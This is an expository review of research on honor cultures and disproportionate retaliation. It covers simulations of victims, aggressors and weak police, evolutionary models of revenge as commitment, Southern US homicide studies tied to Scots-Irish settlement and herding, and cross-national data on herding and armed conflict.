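Nowak, Gelfand and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures*, simulated human conflicts and gave victims the option of calling an authority. They placed agents on a grid of 100 by 100 cells and linked each to its 48 nearest neighbors and, on average, to one agent anywhere on the grid. A quarter of the agents started with each of four strategies:

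- Aggressive agents attack those who seem weaker.
- Honor agents always fight back when challenged, even against someone stronger.
- Rational agents fight back if they think they are stronger and otherwise give in.
- Interest agents call the police.

Each agent has a strength, which fighting uses up, and a reputation, which is all that others can see. An agent whose strength falls too low dies, and its replacement usually takes the strategy of one of its contacts, so strategies that preserve strength spread.

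In the model, fighting back improves a victim's reputation even if he loses, because enduring a fight with a stronger attacker counts as courage. Giving in damages his reputation, and calling the police damages it more, since others conclude that he will never fight. If the police come, the attacker loses more strength than he would by losing a fight. If they don't, the victim loses strength and the attacker's reputation grows.

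The researchers varied how often the police responded effectively, from never to always, and how much strength an agent needed to survive. They ran each of 5,500 combinations ten times, for 55,000 runs of 50,000 steps each.

Honor agents survived where the police were unreliable, even in very harsh environments. When the police were effective more than half the time, only a few honor agents remained, even where survival was easy. Aggressive agents flourished and declined under the same conditions as honor agents. Where the police were reliable, rational and interest agents replaced both.

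No strategy stayed dominant when police were rarely effective. In one run with police who were effective 5% of the time, aggressive agents spread first, displacing those who gave in or called for help. Honor agents then spread along the borders of the aggressive clusters and into them. When few aggressors were left, rational agents displaced the honor agents, which allowed the aggressors to return. Nowak and colleagues compare this to predator-prey cycles, with honor agents as the predators and aggressors as the prey.

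In one further experiment, the researchers left out honor agents, and only aggressive agents survived when the police were weak. In another, they fixed every honor agent's reputation at birth, so that fighting back could not improve it. Honor agents almost disappeared, and aggressive agents took over again. Always fighting back therefore succeeded only because others learned of it and stayed away.

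These results support an important part of the culture-of-honor hypothesis. Exploiters and weak authorities together favor agents who fight back no matter how much it harms them. But the advantage lasts only as long as there are enough exploiters, and a reliable authority removes it. Similar patterns appeared with many other parameter values, though the 50% mark comes from a model in which a police visit hurts an attacker more than a lost fight does. If visits hurt attackers less, the police would presumably have to come more often. The model also assumes that calling the police ruins a victim's reputation, which may not be true everywhere that has police.

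The simulation cannot show whether honor leads to excessively severe responses, because its agents choose whether to fight but not how hard. It does model how often agents fight, and honor agents answer every challenge. But it doesn't show that they need to, because none of its agents let a fixed share of challenges pass, as generous tit-for-tat does with defections. A more lenient kind of honor might have protected its followers just as well.

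### Toughness without an offence

A reputation for toughness also differs from a reputation for retaliating. *Cooperation Via Intimidation* (Patrzyk and Takáč, 2017) simulates agents that play a prisoner's dilemma and may then attack their partner. Pacifists never attack, avengers attack partners who defected, bullies attack partners who cooperated, and harassers attack everyone. When an agent wins a fight, the loser and eight observers each add the winner to a private list of agents to fear, and they pass names on to others.

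Agents defect on partners who seem weaker and cooperate with those who seem stronger. Each agent keeps a list of those who have won fights and overestimates their strength. Patrzyk and Takáč found that the resulting mutual threats enforced cooperation and held back fights. But the lists don't record what a fight was about, so beating someone who cooperated inspires as much fear as beating someone who cheated. Before running the simulations, Patrzyk and Takáč predicted that harassers would be stable under every combination of parameters they tried.

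In a second version, observers could join fights. Common rules about whom to fight then emerged, and groups of agents kept order by attacking rule-breakers. Observers who care about the reason for a fight can thus direct violence at offenders. If observers notice only who won, agents have just as much reason to attack the innocent.

An audience can provoke a fight that neither side has any other reason to start. *Better Feared than Loved* (Long, 2015) models two rivals, such as gangs, who share the income from a population that supports whichever it fears more. A fight destroys the current income but improves the winner's reputation. If the rivals don't know their relative strength, only the less feared one attacks, hoping to prove people wrong. If each knows its own strength, the more feared one may attack too, because people would see continued peace as a sign of weakness. Long describes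 this as fighting to save face. Such an attack depends on what onlookers expect, so it would be hard to predict from the size of any offence.

### Vengeful preferences as commitments

Unlike the agents in these simulations, which follow fixed rules, people can reconsider whether to retaliate. After a theft, someone who cares only about his own interests will not carry out a threat that would harm him too, unless doing so protects him in future. A vengeful person will retaliate anyway, so his threat is believable. The economist Robert Frank popularized this argument in the 1980s. It treats an apparently irrational emotion as a commitment, a way of binding oneself in advance to act against one's own interests later.

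Whether a preference for revenge benefits its holder depends on who can see it. Suppose a thief can take 3 units from an owner. If robbed, a vengeful owner gives up 1 more unit to make the thief lose 4, while a calculating owner does nothing.

If thieves can tell the two kinds of owner apart, they rob only the calculating ones. Calculating owners lose 3 in each theft and vengeful owners lose nothing, so vengefulness spreads even though each act of revenge loses the owner more than it gains.

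If thieves cannot tell vengeful owners from calculating ones, they must treat all owners alike. As long as fewer than three in four owners are vengeful, stealing is profitable on average. A calculating owner loses 3 in each theft and a vengeful one loses 4, so the vengeful share falls. If more than three in four are vengeful, thieves stay away from everyone. Calculating owners are just as safe as vengeful ones, and whenever a reckless thief steals anyway, vengeful owners lose more. Their share therefore falls until stealing is profitable again.

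Most real cases lie in between. Suppose thieves judge an owner's character correctly with some probability and rob only owners who look calculating. Vengeful owners do better than calculating ones if the thieves are right more than 57% of the time. This threshold rises with the loss the owner takes to get revenge, and reaches 75% if revenge reduces the owner's payoff by 6 instead of 1.

Vengefulness is much harder to establish when it is rare. If only one owner in twenty is vengeful and thieves judge nine in ten owners correctly, most of the owners who look vengeful are misjudged calculating ones. A thief then does best by robbing everyone. He gains from sparing owners who look vengeful only if he judges more than 98% of owners correctly.

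*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) studies deterrence when finding out someone's reputation takes effort. In the example above, suppose that learning for certain which kind of owner he faces lowers a thief's payoff by 0.2. If fewer than 20% of owners are vengeful, he does best to rob everyone without checking. If more than about 93% are vengeful, he does best to rob no one, again without checking, so calculating owners are as safe as vengeful ones. A vengeful owner gains from his own reputation only between these shares, where checking is worthwhile.

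As in repeated games, excessive threats can survive if nobody tests them. If thieves always judge owners correctly, an owner who would make a thief lose 40 is as safe as one who would make him lose 4. When thieves misjudge, selection works against the harsher preference if harsher revenge hurts the avenger more, because each mistaken theft leads him to carry it out.

A calculating owner would also like to look vengeful, since that would protect him without any sacrifice. If many calculating owners manage this, thieves will start to ignore appearances. A record of actual revenge is more convincing because an owner has to make sacrifices to acquire it.

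### How much an avenger can afford

Otto (2026) built a model around such records in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement*. In the model, pairs of strangers meet once. One trusts the other and offers a reward for honesty, and the other is either honest or cheats. A cheater gains 1 and the victim loses 1. The victim can then choose how much to give up for revenge. Some of the people they might meet later hear what both of them did.

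Societies in the model hold one of two beliefs. Where people believe in honor, a person who is wronged loses moral standing and regains it by retaliating. Where they believe in dignity, a person loses standing only through his own acts. Every society also contains a few amoral people who always cheat. In an honor society, others assume that a victim who did not retaliate is one of these people and will never punish anyone, so they cheat him. A victim therefore has to take revenge if he wants honest partners later. In a dignity society nobody draws this conclusion, so revenge brings no benefit and victims do not seek it.

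For honor societies, Otto derives an upper limit on what a victim can afford to spend. It depends heavily on patience. The figures below come from Otto's formulas for a society whose moral rules cover everyone and whose members gossip as much as is optimal, when revenge makes the offender lose 0.2:

| Value of next period's payoff compared with the present one's | Most a victim can afford to spend on revenge |
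|---|---|
| 80% | nothing |
| 90% | about 3 |
| 95% | about 10 |

In the last row, a man who was cheated out of 1 could rationally spend ten times his loss to take 0.2 from the cheater. How much he actually has to spend depends on what others consider sufficient, and a society's custom might settle on a modest amount or a ruinous one.

In Otto's model, the excess falls on the avenger, though this may look like disproportionate retaliation. Otto assumes that revenge always takes less from the offender than he gained by cheating instead of being honest. Revenge alone therefore never deters, and the offender never loses as much as the victim did. The retaliation is too small relative to both the offender's gain and the victim's loss, however much the avenger loses by taking it. A model would have to drop Otto's assumption to produce excessively severe retaliation.

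Otto's model predicts more revenge where people believe in honor, are patient, and gossip more. It predicts less revenge where cooperation relies on rewards exchanged between two partners. The patience prediction is the least obvious, since people might associate revenge with hot tempers.

Otto first tested these predictions on 128 preindustrial societies, using 2,552 paragraphs of ethnography to identify which ones practised revenge. Revenge counted only if it required a sacrifice from the avenger, was socially accepted and answered many kinds of offence. Otto measured honor, patience and reciprocity from folklore. A society was 18 to 20 percentage points more likely to practise revenge if it scored one standard deviation higher in honor, 20 to 23 points more likely if it did so in patience, and 20 to 24 points less likely if it did so in reciprocity. The result for honor is partly circular,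 because the folklore measure of honor counts terms for revenge, aggression and anger, but the results for patience and reciprocity don't have this problem.

The second test used surveys from 272 present-day regions in 46 countries, but only 184 regions in 31 countries had the data needed to study revenge. Regions one standard deviation higher in honor scored 0.24 to 0.31 standard deviations higher on people's stated willingness to punish unfair behavior at their own expense. Two of the five estimates for honor were significant only at the 10% level. Patience and reciprocity again had the predicted associations.

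Otto controlled for courts and other central enforcement in most versions of both tests, and the associations with honor remained. Beliefs may therefore matter as well as the authorities that determined the outcome in the simulations by Nowak and colleagues. Neither test measures how much offenders lose, so neither can show whether honor makes revenge more severe than necessary.

### When reputations mean different things

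People can build a reputation for cooperating rather than for punishing. *Culture Clash* (Fouka and Schläpfer, 2022) compares the two. In a punishment-based system, people learn whether someone has punished those who cheated him, and they cheat anyone who hasn't. Under image scoring, they learn whether he has cooperated himself, and they avoid anyone who hasn't. Either system can sustain cooperation within a group, although some people will always find cooperating or punishing not worthwhile.

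In the model, members of the punishment-based group always defect when they meet members of the image-scoring group. The image-scoring group gives its members no credit for punishing, so they have no reason to punish defection. Cooperating also would not improve the defectors' standing in their own group, where only punishing counts.

Some members of the punishment-based group would also punish a stranger who defected, to look tough to their own people. Fear of this makes some members of the image-scoring group cooperate. Only the image-scoring group cooperates, and cooperation is half as common as between two punishment-based groups. Sharing gossip between the groups doesn't restore mutual cooperation, because knowing that a stranger is honest gives a member of the punishment-based group no reason to be honest with him. If members of the image-scoring group can choose whom they deal with,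 they avoid the punishment-based group entirely.

A reputation for retaliating can protect a person from exploitation while leaving them free to exploit others. People who cooperate only when threatened have no reason to avoid exploiting someone who doesn't threaten them.

Fouka and Schläpfer found patterns that fit the model. They used how common revenge and punishment are in a people's folklore as a proxy for punishment-based reputation. Children of immigrants to Europe were more likely to say that they belonged to a group that suffered discrimination if the importance of revenge differed between their parents' country of origin and the host country. As the model predicts, the discrimination came from host countries with less of a revenge tradition and affected people from countries with more of one. Differences in revenge folklore also predicted armed conflict between governments and rebel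 groups, with a one standard deviation larger difference predicting a 0.25 standard deviation higher probability of conflict.

These associations remained after the researchers accounted for folklore about violence and about cheating, which counts against the simpler explanation that some peoples are more violent than others. Still, folklore only indicates what stories people told, and no dataset records which kind of reputation they cared about.

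### What determines severity

In most of these models, the researchers fix how much harm a retaliation does. Patrzyk and Takáč, for example, set the loser's loss at 9 in every fight and vary only the winner's own loss from inflicting it, between 3 and 9. Fouka and Schläpfer also give every punishment the same severity, but they calculate how the level of cooperation in a punishment-based group depends on that severity.

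In their model, people differ in how much they would save by not cooperating. Harsher punishment increases cooperation because it deters people with more to gain. In their illustrative example, nobody can save more than 0.75, and a punishment takes 0.5 from the offender. Raising the punishment to 0.75 would make everyone cooperate with a known punisher, so going above 0.75 wouldn't increase cooperation further. A victim who doesn't know how tempted the next offender will be therefore has a reason to retaliate more harshly than it would take to deter an average one, but only up to the level that would deter the most tempted.

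Severity also changes who prospers. Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Being Unearnest*, simulated four kinds of agent, which differ in whether they are inclined to cooperate and whether they are inclined to punish:

| | Punishes | Doesn't punish |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined to cooperate | Strong reciprocator | Truster |
| Not inclined to cooperate | Exploitive egoist | Opportunist |

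Opportunists cheat trusters, who don't punish them, and offer punishers just enough to appease them. When two punishers fall out, they begin a feud in which each loses the amount of one punishment in each round. Over three rounds, each side loses 6 if every punishment is 2, and 30 if every punishment is 10. Opportunists avoid these losses because they never retaliate.

Hernandez and colleagues found in their simulations that strict demands for cooperation and severe punishments could reduce voluntary cooperation, because opportunists, who did only what they had to, displaced more altruistic agents. The opportunists also helped strong reciprocators flourish, since reciprocators can extract some cooperation from them while trusters get none. Some strategies needed a critical mass at the start to succeed, like the vengeful owners in the example above.

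The researchers set the harsher punishments in these simulations themselves, so the results show how severity affects a society, not whether it would evolve. *Societal threat and cultural variation in the strength of social norms* (Roos, Gelfand and colleagues, 2015) addresses that second question more directly. It let the strength of norms evolve and found that societies under greater threat developed stronger norms and punished deviance more. But a threatened society may need more punishment to hold together, so the increase alone doesn't show that its members punish more than deterrence requires.

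## Homicide records and the culture of honor in the American South

Homicide records provide evidence of how harshly real people retaliate, which models cannot, though they cover only the most severe responses. Researchers have used these records to test the culture-of-honor hypothesis mainly in the American South, where many early white settlers came from herding families in Scotland, the north of Ireland and the English borderlands. If the hypothesis is right, white Southerners should be more likely than other Americans to kill over an insult, even though few of them still keep herds.

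### Killings that start as arguments

Nisbett (1993), in *Violence and U.S. Regional Culture*, concluded that homicide among white men was more common in the South, and in parts of the West that Southerners first settled, than in the rest of the country, and that the gap was widest in small towns. Gilbert, in *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*, describes Nisbett's comparison of 101 mostly white towns in the South, Southwest and North, each with 10,000 to 50,000 residents. After Nisbett controlled for poverty, murders among acquaintances were three times as common in the Southern towns as in the Northern ones. In towns of 50,000 to 200,000, they were twice as common. The gap seems to disappear in big cities, according to *Reason* magazine's review of Nisbett and Cohen's 1996 book, *Culture of Honor*.

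The gap also depends on how the killing came about. American police forces report to the FBI whether a killing arose from an argument or happened during another felony, such as a robbery. In *Culture, Social Organization, and Patterns of Violence*, Cohen (1998) reports that he and Nisbett found homicide rates in the South and West up to four times those in the North, depending on the places compared, but only killings in arguments were more common there. Black homicide rates did not differ between North and South, which suggests that the cause is something particular to white Southerners rather than living in the South.

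The split between killings in arguments and killings during felonies is the most useful part of this evidence. If Southern towns were simply more lawless, robbers there should kill more often too. The split also helps separate retaliation from exploitation, because a robber who kills is exploiting his victim, whereas a man who kills in an argument is often responding to something the other man did, perhaps only an insult or a shove. Measured by harm, killing someone over an insult is about as disproportionate as retaliation can be. But the "argument" category doesn't record who started the quarrel, and some of the killers will have started it themselves.

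Judging whether the response exceeds what deterrence requires is much harder. Deterrence depends on the expected loss, and nearly all insults end without a death, in the South as elsewhere. Researchers would need to know how many insults there were and what happened after each to calculate that loss, but nobody records this.

A small difference in how people usually respond can also produce a threefold difference in killings. Suppose that the force of men's responses to an insult follows a bell curve, and that only responses at least four standard deviations above the Northern average are lethal, which is about 3 in 100,000 responses in the North. Moving the whole curve up by just over a quarter of a standard deviation would triple the killings. Homicide rates are therefore a poor guide to how disproportionate ordinary retaliation is.

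In the national opinion surveys that Gilbert describes, Southerners were no more likely than Northerners to approve of violence in general, or of the police beating suspects. But 36% of Southerners and 18% of Northerners said that a man could kill to defend his home, and 80% of Southerners and 67% of Northerners said that he had the right to kill to defend his family. Southerners were also twice as likely to approve of a man hitting a drunk who bumps into him when he is out with his wife. As the hypothesis predicts, the regions differed over violence used for protection or in response to insult. The difference was one of degree, since most Northerners also approved of killing to defend one's family.

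### Herding counties and the re-analyses

The North and South differ in many ways besides their settlers' ancestry, so a gap between them could have many causes. Comparing places within the South removes some of these differences. Nisbett reported that homicide rates were high in the South's rural counties and smaller towns, especially where farmers herded animals. If vulnerability to theft produced the norm, the norm should be strongest in those herding areas. But the South's herding areas were also hilly, remote and often poor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of herding.

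Criminologists soon challenged the use of county data. Chu, Loftin and Rivera (2000) examined the herding hypothesis in *Herding and Homicide*. They then re-analysed another county study, by Cohen, in *Do Strong Communities Increase Homicide?* (Rivera, Chu and Loftin, 2002). Loftin and David McDowall returned to Cohen's study a year later.

Cohen had predicted that stability would make violent answers to insults more common in communities that approve of them, because people who stay in one place have reputations to keep and neighbors who enforce the norm. Criminologists usually expect stable communities and families to restrain violence. Cohen examined killings by non-Hispanic white men aged 15 to 39 between 1980 and 1983, and measured a county's stability partly by how many residents had lived in the same house, or at least the same county, five years earlier. In the South and West, killings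 that arose from arguments were more common in stable counties. In the North, they were slightly less common in stable counties, but that difference could be due to chance.

Loftin and McDowall (2003), in *Regional Culture and Patterns of Homicide*, examined data for 3,102 counties and found little association between community stability and white men's homicide rates in any region. They attributed the earlier result to records that missed many homicides, leaving a very large number of counties with a rate of zero, and to a few small counties whose extremely high rates dominated the estimates.

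A few counties with small populations can create or hide a pattern, because a single killing changes their rates so much. If a county has 500 white men between 15 and 39, and one of them kills someone in an argument during the four years, its rate is 50 per 100,000 a year. If none of them does, or the police don't report it, the rate is zero.

Loftin and McDowall concluded that the theory would remain unconfirmed until someone had better data and methods suited to them. Their criticism applies most directly to Cohen's claim about stable communities. The difference between argument and felony killings and the gap between Northern and Southern towns are separate findings. But any comparison of herding and farming counties also relies on rural places with few people and few killings, so it is open to the same problem.

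Later studies found a weaker and more conditional effect of herding. An analysis of 497 counties and groups of counties in 12 Southern states found more killings by white men arising from arguments where Presbyterian churches, a sign of Scots-Irish settlement, had coincided with large numbers of cattle and pigs in 1850. Such killings were rarer where crops had dominated. In a 2010 draft of *A History of Violence*, the economist Pauline Grosjean reported that Scots-Irish settlement had a stronger effect in counties with many pigs and sheep, and took this as confirming that the culture of honor came from herding. In the 2014 published version, she reported that livestock numbers had no significant association with violence by themselves and strengthened the effect of Scots-Irish settlement only in the South. She concluded that neither the settlers' occupation nor their culture could alone explain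 why the norm survived, and turned to the quality of local institutions instead.

### Scots-Irish settlers and weak institutions

The Scots-Irish were Protestants from Ulster whose families had mostly come from the border between England and Scotland, where centuries of war had left little law to rely on. Over 200,000 of them moved to America between 1717 and 1775. Grosjean groups them with settlers who came directly from Scotland.

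The Scots-Irish had a violent reputation from the start. Grosjean cites court and other records showing that, in New England and Virginia between 1676 and 1800, they were less than 4% of the population but 18% of the killers. In 65% of these cases the victim was also Scottish or Irish. This is what we would expect if the killings came from quarrels over standing within a community, though people also mostly quarrel with those they live among.

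Grosjean compared the share of Scots-Irish settlers in each county in the 1790 census with the county's average homicide rate between 2000 and 2007. Across all 147 counties for which the census gives settlers' origins, the two had no significant relationship after Grosjean controlled for other differences. In the Deep South, which here means Virginia and the Carolinas, the relationship was strong. Each additional percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers was associated with a 25% higher rate of homicide by white offenders, or about half a killing more per 100,000 white residents a year, and a 17% higher homicide rate overall. A percentage point is a large difference here, because the average share in the Deep South was only about 3%. When counties were compared only with others in the same state, the figures fell to 18% and 12%.

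Settlement explained about a tenth of the variation in white homicide rates across the Deep South's counties. That is substantial for something that happened more than 200 years earlier, but most of the variation has other causes. The estimates also rest on only 39 counties, so a few unusual ones could change them a great deal.

The kind of violence fits the hypothesis. The additional killings in Southern counties with more Scots-Irish settlers were between acquaintances, typically with a handgun or a blunt object such as a hammer. Counties with more Scots-Irish settlers did not have consistently more robbery or drunkenness. Data on killings by relationship and weapon are sparser, and the estimates were barely significant when Grosjean compared counties within states.

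Grosjean then asked why the effect had survived only in the South, although the Scots-Irish had once been equally violent in New England and Virginia. Grosjean proposes that courts and sheriffs took over settling disputes in the North, while in the South they stayed weak and a man's reputation for violence remained useful. To test this, Grosjean used two measures of early institutions. The first is the age of the county, because sheriffs, courts and jails arrived only when a county was formally created. The second is the number of newspapers per person in 1840, on the grounds that a local press makes officials more accountable. The table shows how much higher homicide was for each additional percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers.

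| County's early institutions | All homicides | Homicides by white offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average age, average number of newspapers | 18% higher | 15% higher |
| Newest county, fewest newspapers | 54% higher | 80% higher |
| Oldest county, most newspapers | lower | lower |

The last two rows describe hypothetical counties at the extremes of both measures, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The direction agrees with the simulations by Nowak and colleagues, in which agents who always fought back died out once the police became reliable. The effect of Scots-Irish settlement in the American South has faded slowly, shrinking by about 3.4% a year between 1980 and 2007, a rate that would halve it every 20 years. Attitudes have also changed. Southerners of Scots-Irish descent are more likely than others to keep a weapon at home and to distrust the federal government and the Supreme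 Court, but mainly if they were born before 1953.

### Migrants from violent states

Even the best county comparison cannot show whether violence comes from the people or the place, because the descendants of violent settlers often still live where their ancestors did. Larsen, Lenz and Mikkelborg (2025), in *Migration and the Persistence of Violence*, separated the two by following white Americans who moved from one state to another. Death certificates record a homicide victim's birthplace and residence. The researchers compared the rate at which members of each migrant group became homicide victims with the white homicide rate in their birth state between 1933 and 1942, the first decade with records for every state.

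Migrants kept much of their home state's homicide risk. By 1959–61, nearly 1.4 million people born in Kentucky, then the most dangerous state for white people, were living in Ohio and Indiana. They died by homicide at almost three times the rate of the locals. The pattern also holds for people who moved from a safe region to a dangerous one.

| White residents, 1959–61 | Homicide deaths per 100,000 a year |
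|---|---|
| Born in Kentucky, living in Ohio or Indiana | 5.3 |
| Born in Ohio or Indiana and still there | 1.8 |
| Born in the South, moved to another Southern state | 5.9 |
| Born in the Northeast, living in the South | 2.8 |
| Born in the Northeast and still there | 1.6 |

Among people who had stayed in their birth state, a 10% higher homicide rate there in the 1930s was associated with a rate about 9% higher in 1959–61. Among migrants of the same age living in the same state, a 10% higher 1930s rate in their birth state was associated with a rate about 5% higher, so roughly half of the difference persisted among people who moved. That share fell to about 40% in 1979–91 and 30% in 2000–17. Results were similar when Larsen and colleagues compared migrants within the same county. The pattern also appeared among married women, in killings with and without guns, and, in the later periods,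 among people over 75.

The data cover victims because no reliable national records give killers' birthplaces. Larsen and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, since most homicides arise from personal conflicts and groups with many victims usually have many offenders. In a feud, for example, a man who kills in revenge may later be killed himself.

In 1959–61, the old homicide rate of migrants' birth state strongly predicted their risk in larger migrant groups but hardly predicted it in groups of below-average size. This may be because a man surrounded by people from home still has an audience that expects him to fight back, and he is also more likely to quarrel with someone who will not back down. Larsen and colleagues call these estimates imprecise and treat them as only suggestive.

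To find out what migrants might bring with them, the researchers also surveyed 7,494 white Americans, almost half of them migrants. People who grew up in historically violent states were more likely to see the world as dangerous, to rely on family instead of the police, and to agree that a real man doesn't back down from a fight. When the survey described provocations, such as someone pouring a drink over a man's head in a bar, migrants from violent states expected both their friends and typical people back home to respond more aggressively. They also said they would respond more aggressively themselves, but that difference was smaller and could be due to chance. These migrants may still have had a clear idea of the norm but followed it less.

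The differences in the survey were small, and Larsen and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism. The study starts from how violent each state was in the 1930s and does not test whether herding explains that violence.

### Poverty, slavery, selective migration and courts

Poverty is the rival explanation with the most support. Nisbett found that it did not fully account for the regional gap, and his comparison of small towns took it into account. But *Regional variation in the effect of structural factors on homicide*, a study of rural counties around 2000, finds that white homicide rates are higher in the former Confederate states, but that this regional effect disappears once the analysis includes economic deprivation. *Reason* reviewed Nisbett and Cohen's book favorably but also granted that poverty may be part of the cause.

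Poverty explains less well which people are at risk. White migrants from violent states were on average better educated and better off than their new neighbors, yet more of them died by homicide. Among the most educated migrant groups, this effect was weaker, and for 2000–17 it was too small to distinguish from chance. Grosjean found that counties with more Scots-Irish settlers had, if anything, higher incomes and literacy. In *Revisiting the southern culture of violence*, Lee, Bankston and colleagues (2007) found that rural counties with more Southern-born white residents had more argument killings by white people, including outside the South. Poverty may therefore explain much of the average gap between regions, while culture explains some of the differences between groups living side by side.

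Slavery is a weaker candidate as a direct cause. Nisbett and Cohen noted that the highest white homicide rates in the South were in the areas without slavery. These areas were also cooler, so summer heat does not explain the pattern either. Grosjean's results held after accounting for the number of slaves in each county in 1790. Slavery could still have contributed indirectly by leaving the Deep South with weak public institutions. Larsen and colleagues found that migrants from states with large non-white populations, mostly in the Deep South, had a higher risk of homicide, and suggested that the region's history of extraction and weak government may be one reason.

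Selective migration could produce the pattern without any lasting norm if unusually violent people chose to settle in certain places. Grosjean compared the Scots-Irish with German settlers, who arrived at about the same time for similar reasons and took the same road south. The share of German settlers was not significantly related to homicide in the South. Grosjean also used a county's distance from Shallow Ford, a river crossing on that road, to predict where the Scots-Irish had settled. The crossing is still undeveloped, so it has no obvious connection with killings today except through the settlers who passed it. In the Deep South, this method made the estimate for white offenders about one and a half times as large. The estimate for all homicides was no longer significant after also accounting for differences between states.

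Grosjean found that counties with weak early institutions were more violent only if many Scots-Irish had settled there. This counts against explaining the violence by weak courts alone, which would require that people anywhere turn to violence when the law will not help them. However, the data on institutions are the least secure part of the study. Grosjean had no independent way to predict which counties would have good courts, and advises caution because something else may have caused both poor institutions and later violence.

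### Whether a violent reputation protected anyone

According to the culture-of-honor hypothesis, harsh retaliation became the norm because it protected herding families from theft. The homicide studies do not test this explanation, because none of them counts the thefts that a family's reputation prevented or tracks what happened to families who let offences pass.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that habits such as toughness and distrust of the police may have kept people safe in dangerous states but put them at risk in safer ones. Their figures fit only the second claim. If readiness to fight protected a man from being killed in the South, newcomers from the Northeast, who presumably had less of it, should have been killed more often than Southerners there, but they were killed about half as often. A violent reputation might still have prevented thefts and bullying while raising the risk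 of death, and Northerners may have benefited from living among people whom thieves were afraid to rob. But these data provide no evidence that those who retaliated most were safest.

The Southern evidence also does little to show whether exploitation makes people retaliate harshly if they did not do so before. German settlers in the South faced the same distant courts as the Scots-Irish but did not have the same effect on homicide, and weak institutions alone did not make a county violent. The frontier seems to have preserved a norm that some settlers brought with them. Theft may not have been the norm's only source, since Nisbett traced part of it to 17th-century English cavaliers, who had learned from medieval ideals of knighthood that they must answer an insult with force. To find out whether exploitation itself produces the norm, researchers have to compare many societies with different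 histories, as Cao, Enke and colleagues (2025) do in *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor* with worldwide data on herding.

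## Herding, farming and feuding societies worldwide

Cao and colleagues compare societies using the Ethnographic Atlas, a database in which the anthropologist George Murdock described how 1,265 ethnic groups lived before industrialization. They score each group by the share of its living that came from animals, provided its main animal was one that people take out to open pasture, such as sheep, cattle, camels or reindeer. Groups that mainly kept other animals, such as pigs or chickens, score zero, because thieves have more opportunity to take animals that graze away from home. Across the 1,127 groups with enough information, the average score is 14%. About a third score below 5%, and one in twenty scores above 50%.

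The researchers then match these groups to the languages people speak today and compare speakers of different languages within the same country. National laws and governments therefore can't explain the differences they find, although local courts and police might.

### Conflicts that follow other conflicts

Cao and colleagues first counted deadly clashes involving organized armed groups between 1989 and 2016, leaving out wars between states. Most of these clashes were small. About three-quarters involved government forces, and half of those killed no more than two people. A group whose herding score was one standard deviation (about 15 percentage points) higher had about a tenth of a standard deviation more clashes. For a group that already had many clashes, that means roughly 15% more. The estimate barely changed when the researchers accounted for terrain, population density, ethnic divisions,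 religion and political discrimination against the group.

The timing of the clashes is better evidence of revenge than their number. After a year without a clash, groups with a herding past were no more likely than others to have one, so all of their additional conflict followed earlier conflict. Measured in ten-day periods, the effect of herding was largest in the first ten days after a clash and close to zero after about 40 days. The researchers cite ethnographers who found that herders strike back quickly so that the enemy knows which wrong they are answering. Retaliating quickly also lowers the penalty needed for deterrence, as in the repeated games.

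Clashes might also cluster in time because a battle continues, so Cao and colleagues looked for revenge directly in a database of African conflicts that includes a short description of most events. Only 1,973 of about 130,000 descriptions mention revenge or something close to it, though many are too brief to give a motive. By their estimates, a herding score 10 points higher raises by about 30% a group's odds of having had at least one revenge-related clash rather than no clash at all. It raises the odds of having had only other kinds of clash by about 2%, which could be chance.

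That contrast probably overstates the difference. A group with a hundred clashes is much more likely than a group with two to have one that looks like revenge, so anything that makes conflict more frequent would produce some of the difference. The researchers also compared single events, which avoids this problem, and found that descriptions mentioning herders were more likely to mention revenge.

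If a reputation for revenge protects herders, others should attack them less often. Cao and colleagues regard their results as consistent with deterrence because herding groups did not have more conflict than other groups when there had been none before. But they didn't have less conflict either. Herders may be more tempting targets, in which case equal rates of first attack could hide some protection, but the data don't show any.

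### Attitudes to revenge

The researchers next looked at attitudes to revenge, using a survey of about 74,000 people in 75 countries. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how willing they were to do three things even if it left them worse off: punish someone who treated them unfairly, punish someone who treated others unfairly, and take revenge at the first opportunity.

To measure older attitudes, the researchers used a catalogue of 2,564 folklore motifs and counted the concepts related to violence, deterrence, punishment and revenge in the stories of about 1,100 groups. They also used anthropologists' codings of whether people in 60 preindustrial societies disapproved of violence, tolerated it, accepted it or valued it. The table shows how much each measure rises when dependence on herding is one standard deviation higher.

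| Measure | Rise, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Willingness to punish and take revenge, combined | 0.07 |
| Themes of violence and revenge in folklore | 0.15 to 0.17 |
| Acceptance of violence against other societies | 0.22 to 0.26 |
| Acceptance of violence within the society | 0.24 |
| Acceptance of violence within the local community | 0.13 to 0.15, could be chance |

The survey effect is small. Men scored 0.16 standard deviations higher than women, about twice the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in herding. The question that used the word "revenge" had the weakest link with herding. Going from no dependence on herding to complete dependence would raise the average answer to it by about one point out of ten, and the estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

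A folktale about punishment may describe a judge rather than an avenger, so Cao and colleagues had a language model read each motif in context, and got similar results. The folklore effect is larger than the survey effect. The average group had about half of these concepts in its stories, and a group that lived entirely from herding would have 16 to 22 percentage points more of them than a group with no herds.

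In the 60 societies, herding made people more accepting of violence towards outsiders and towards other members of their society, but had no clear link with violence inside the local community. With so few societies, the estimate is imprecise, and a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Still, the result makes it harder to explain the American South and the rest of the world by the same mechanism, since the Southern killings were mostly between acquaintances.

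### National homicide rates and student surveys

*Herding and Homicide Across Nations* (Altheimer, 2013) found little support for the idea that countries with more herding have more homicide. It also tested whether the type of herding mattered, and found no consistent support for a stronger effect in weak states. Altheimer concluded that the results did not support a worldwide link between herding and violence.

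Altheimer's result doesn't contradict the one on armed clashes. National homicide rates average over herders, farmers and city dwellers, and countries differ in so many other ways that a modest effect could easily disappear. Most homicides also arise from quarrels between individuals, whereas Cao and colleagues counted fights that involved organized groups. But the original hypothesis was about individuals who kill over insults and thefts, and the evidence for that still comes mainly from the United States.

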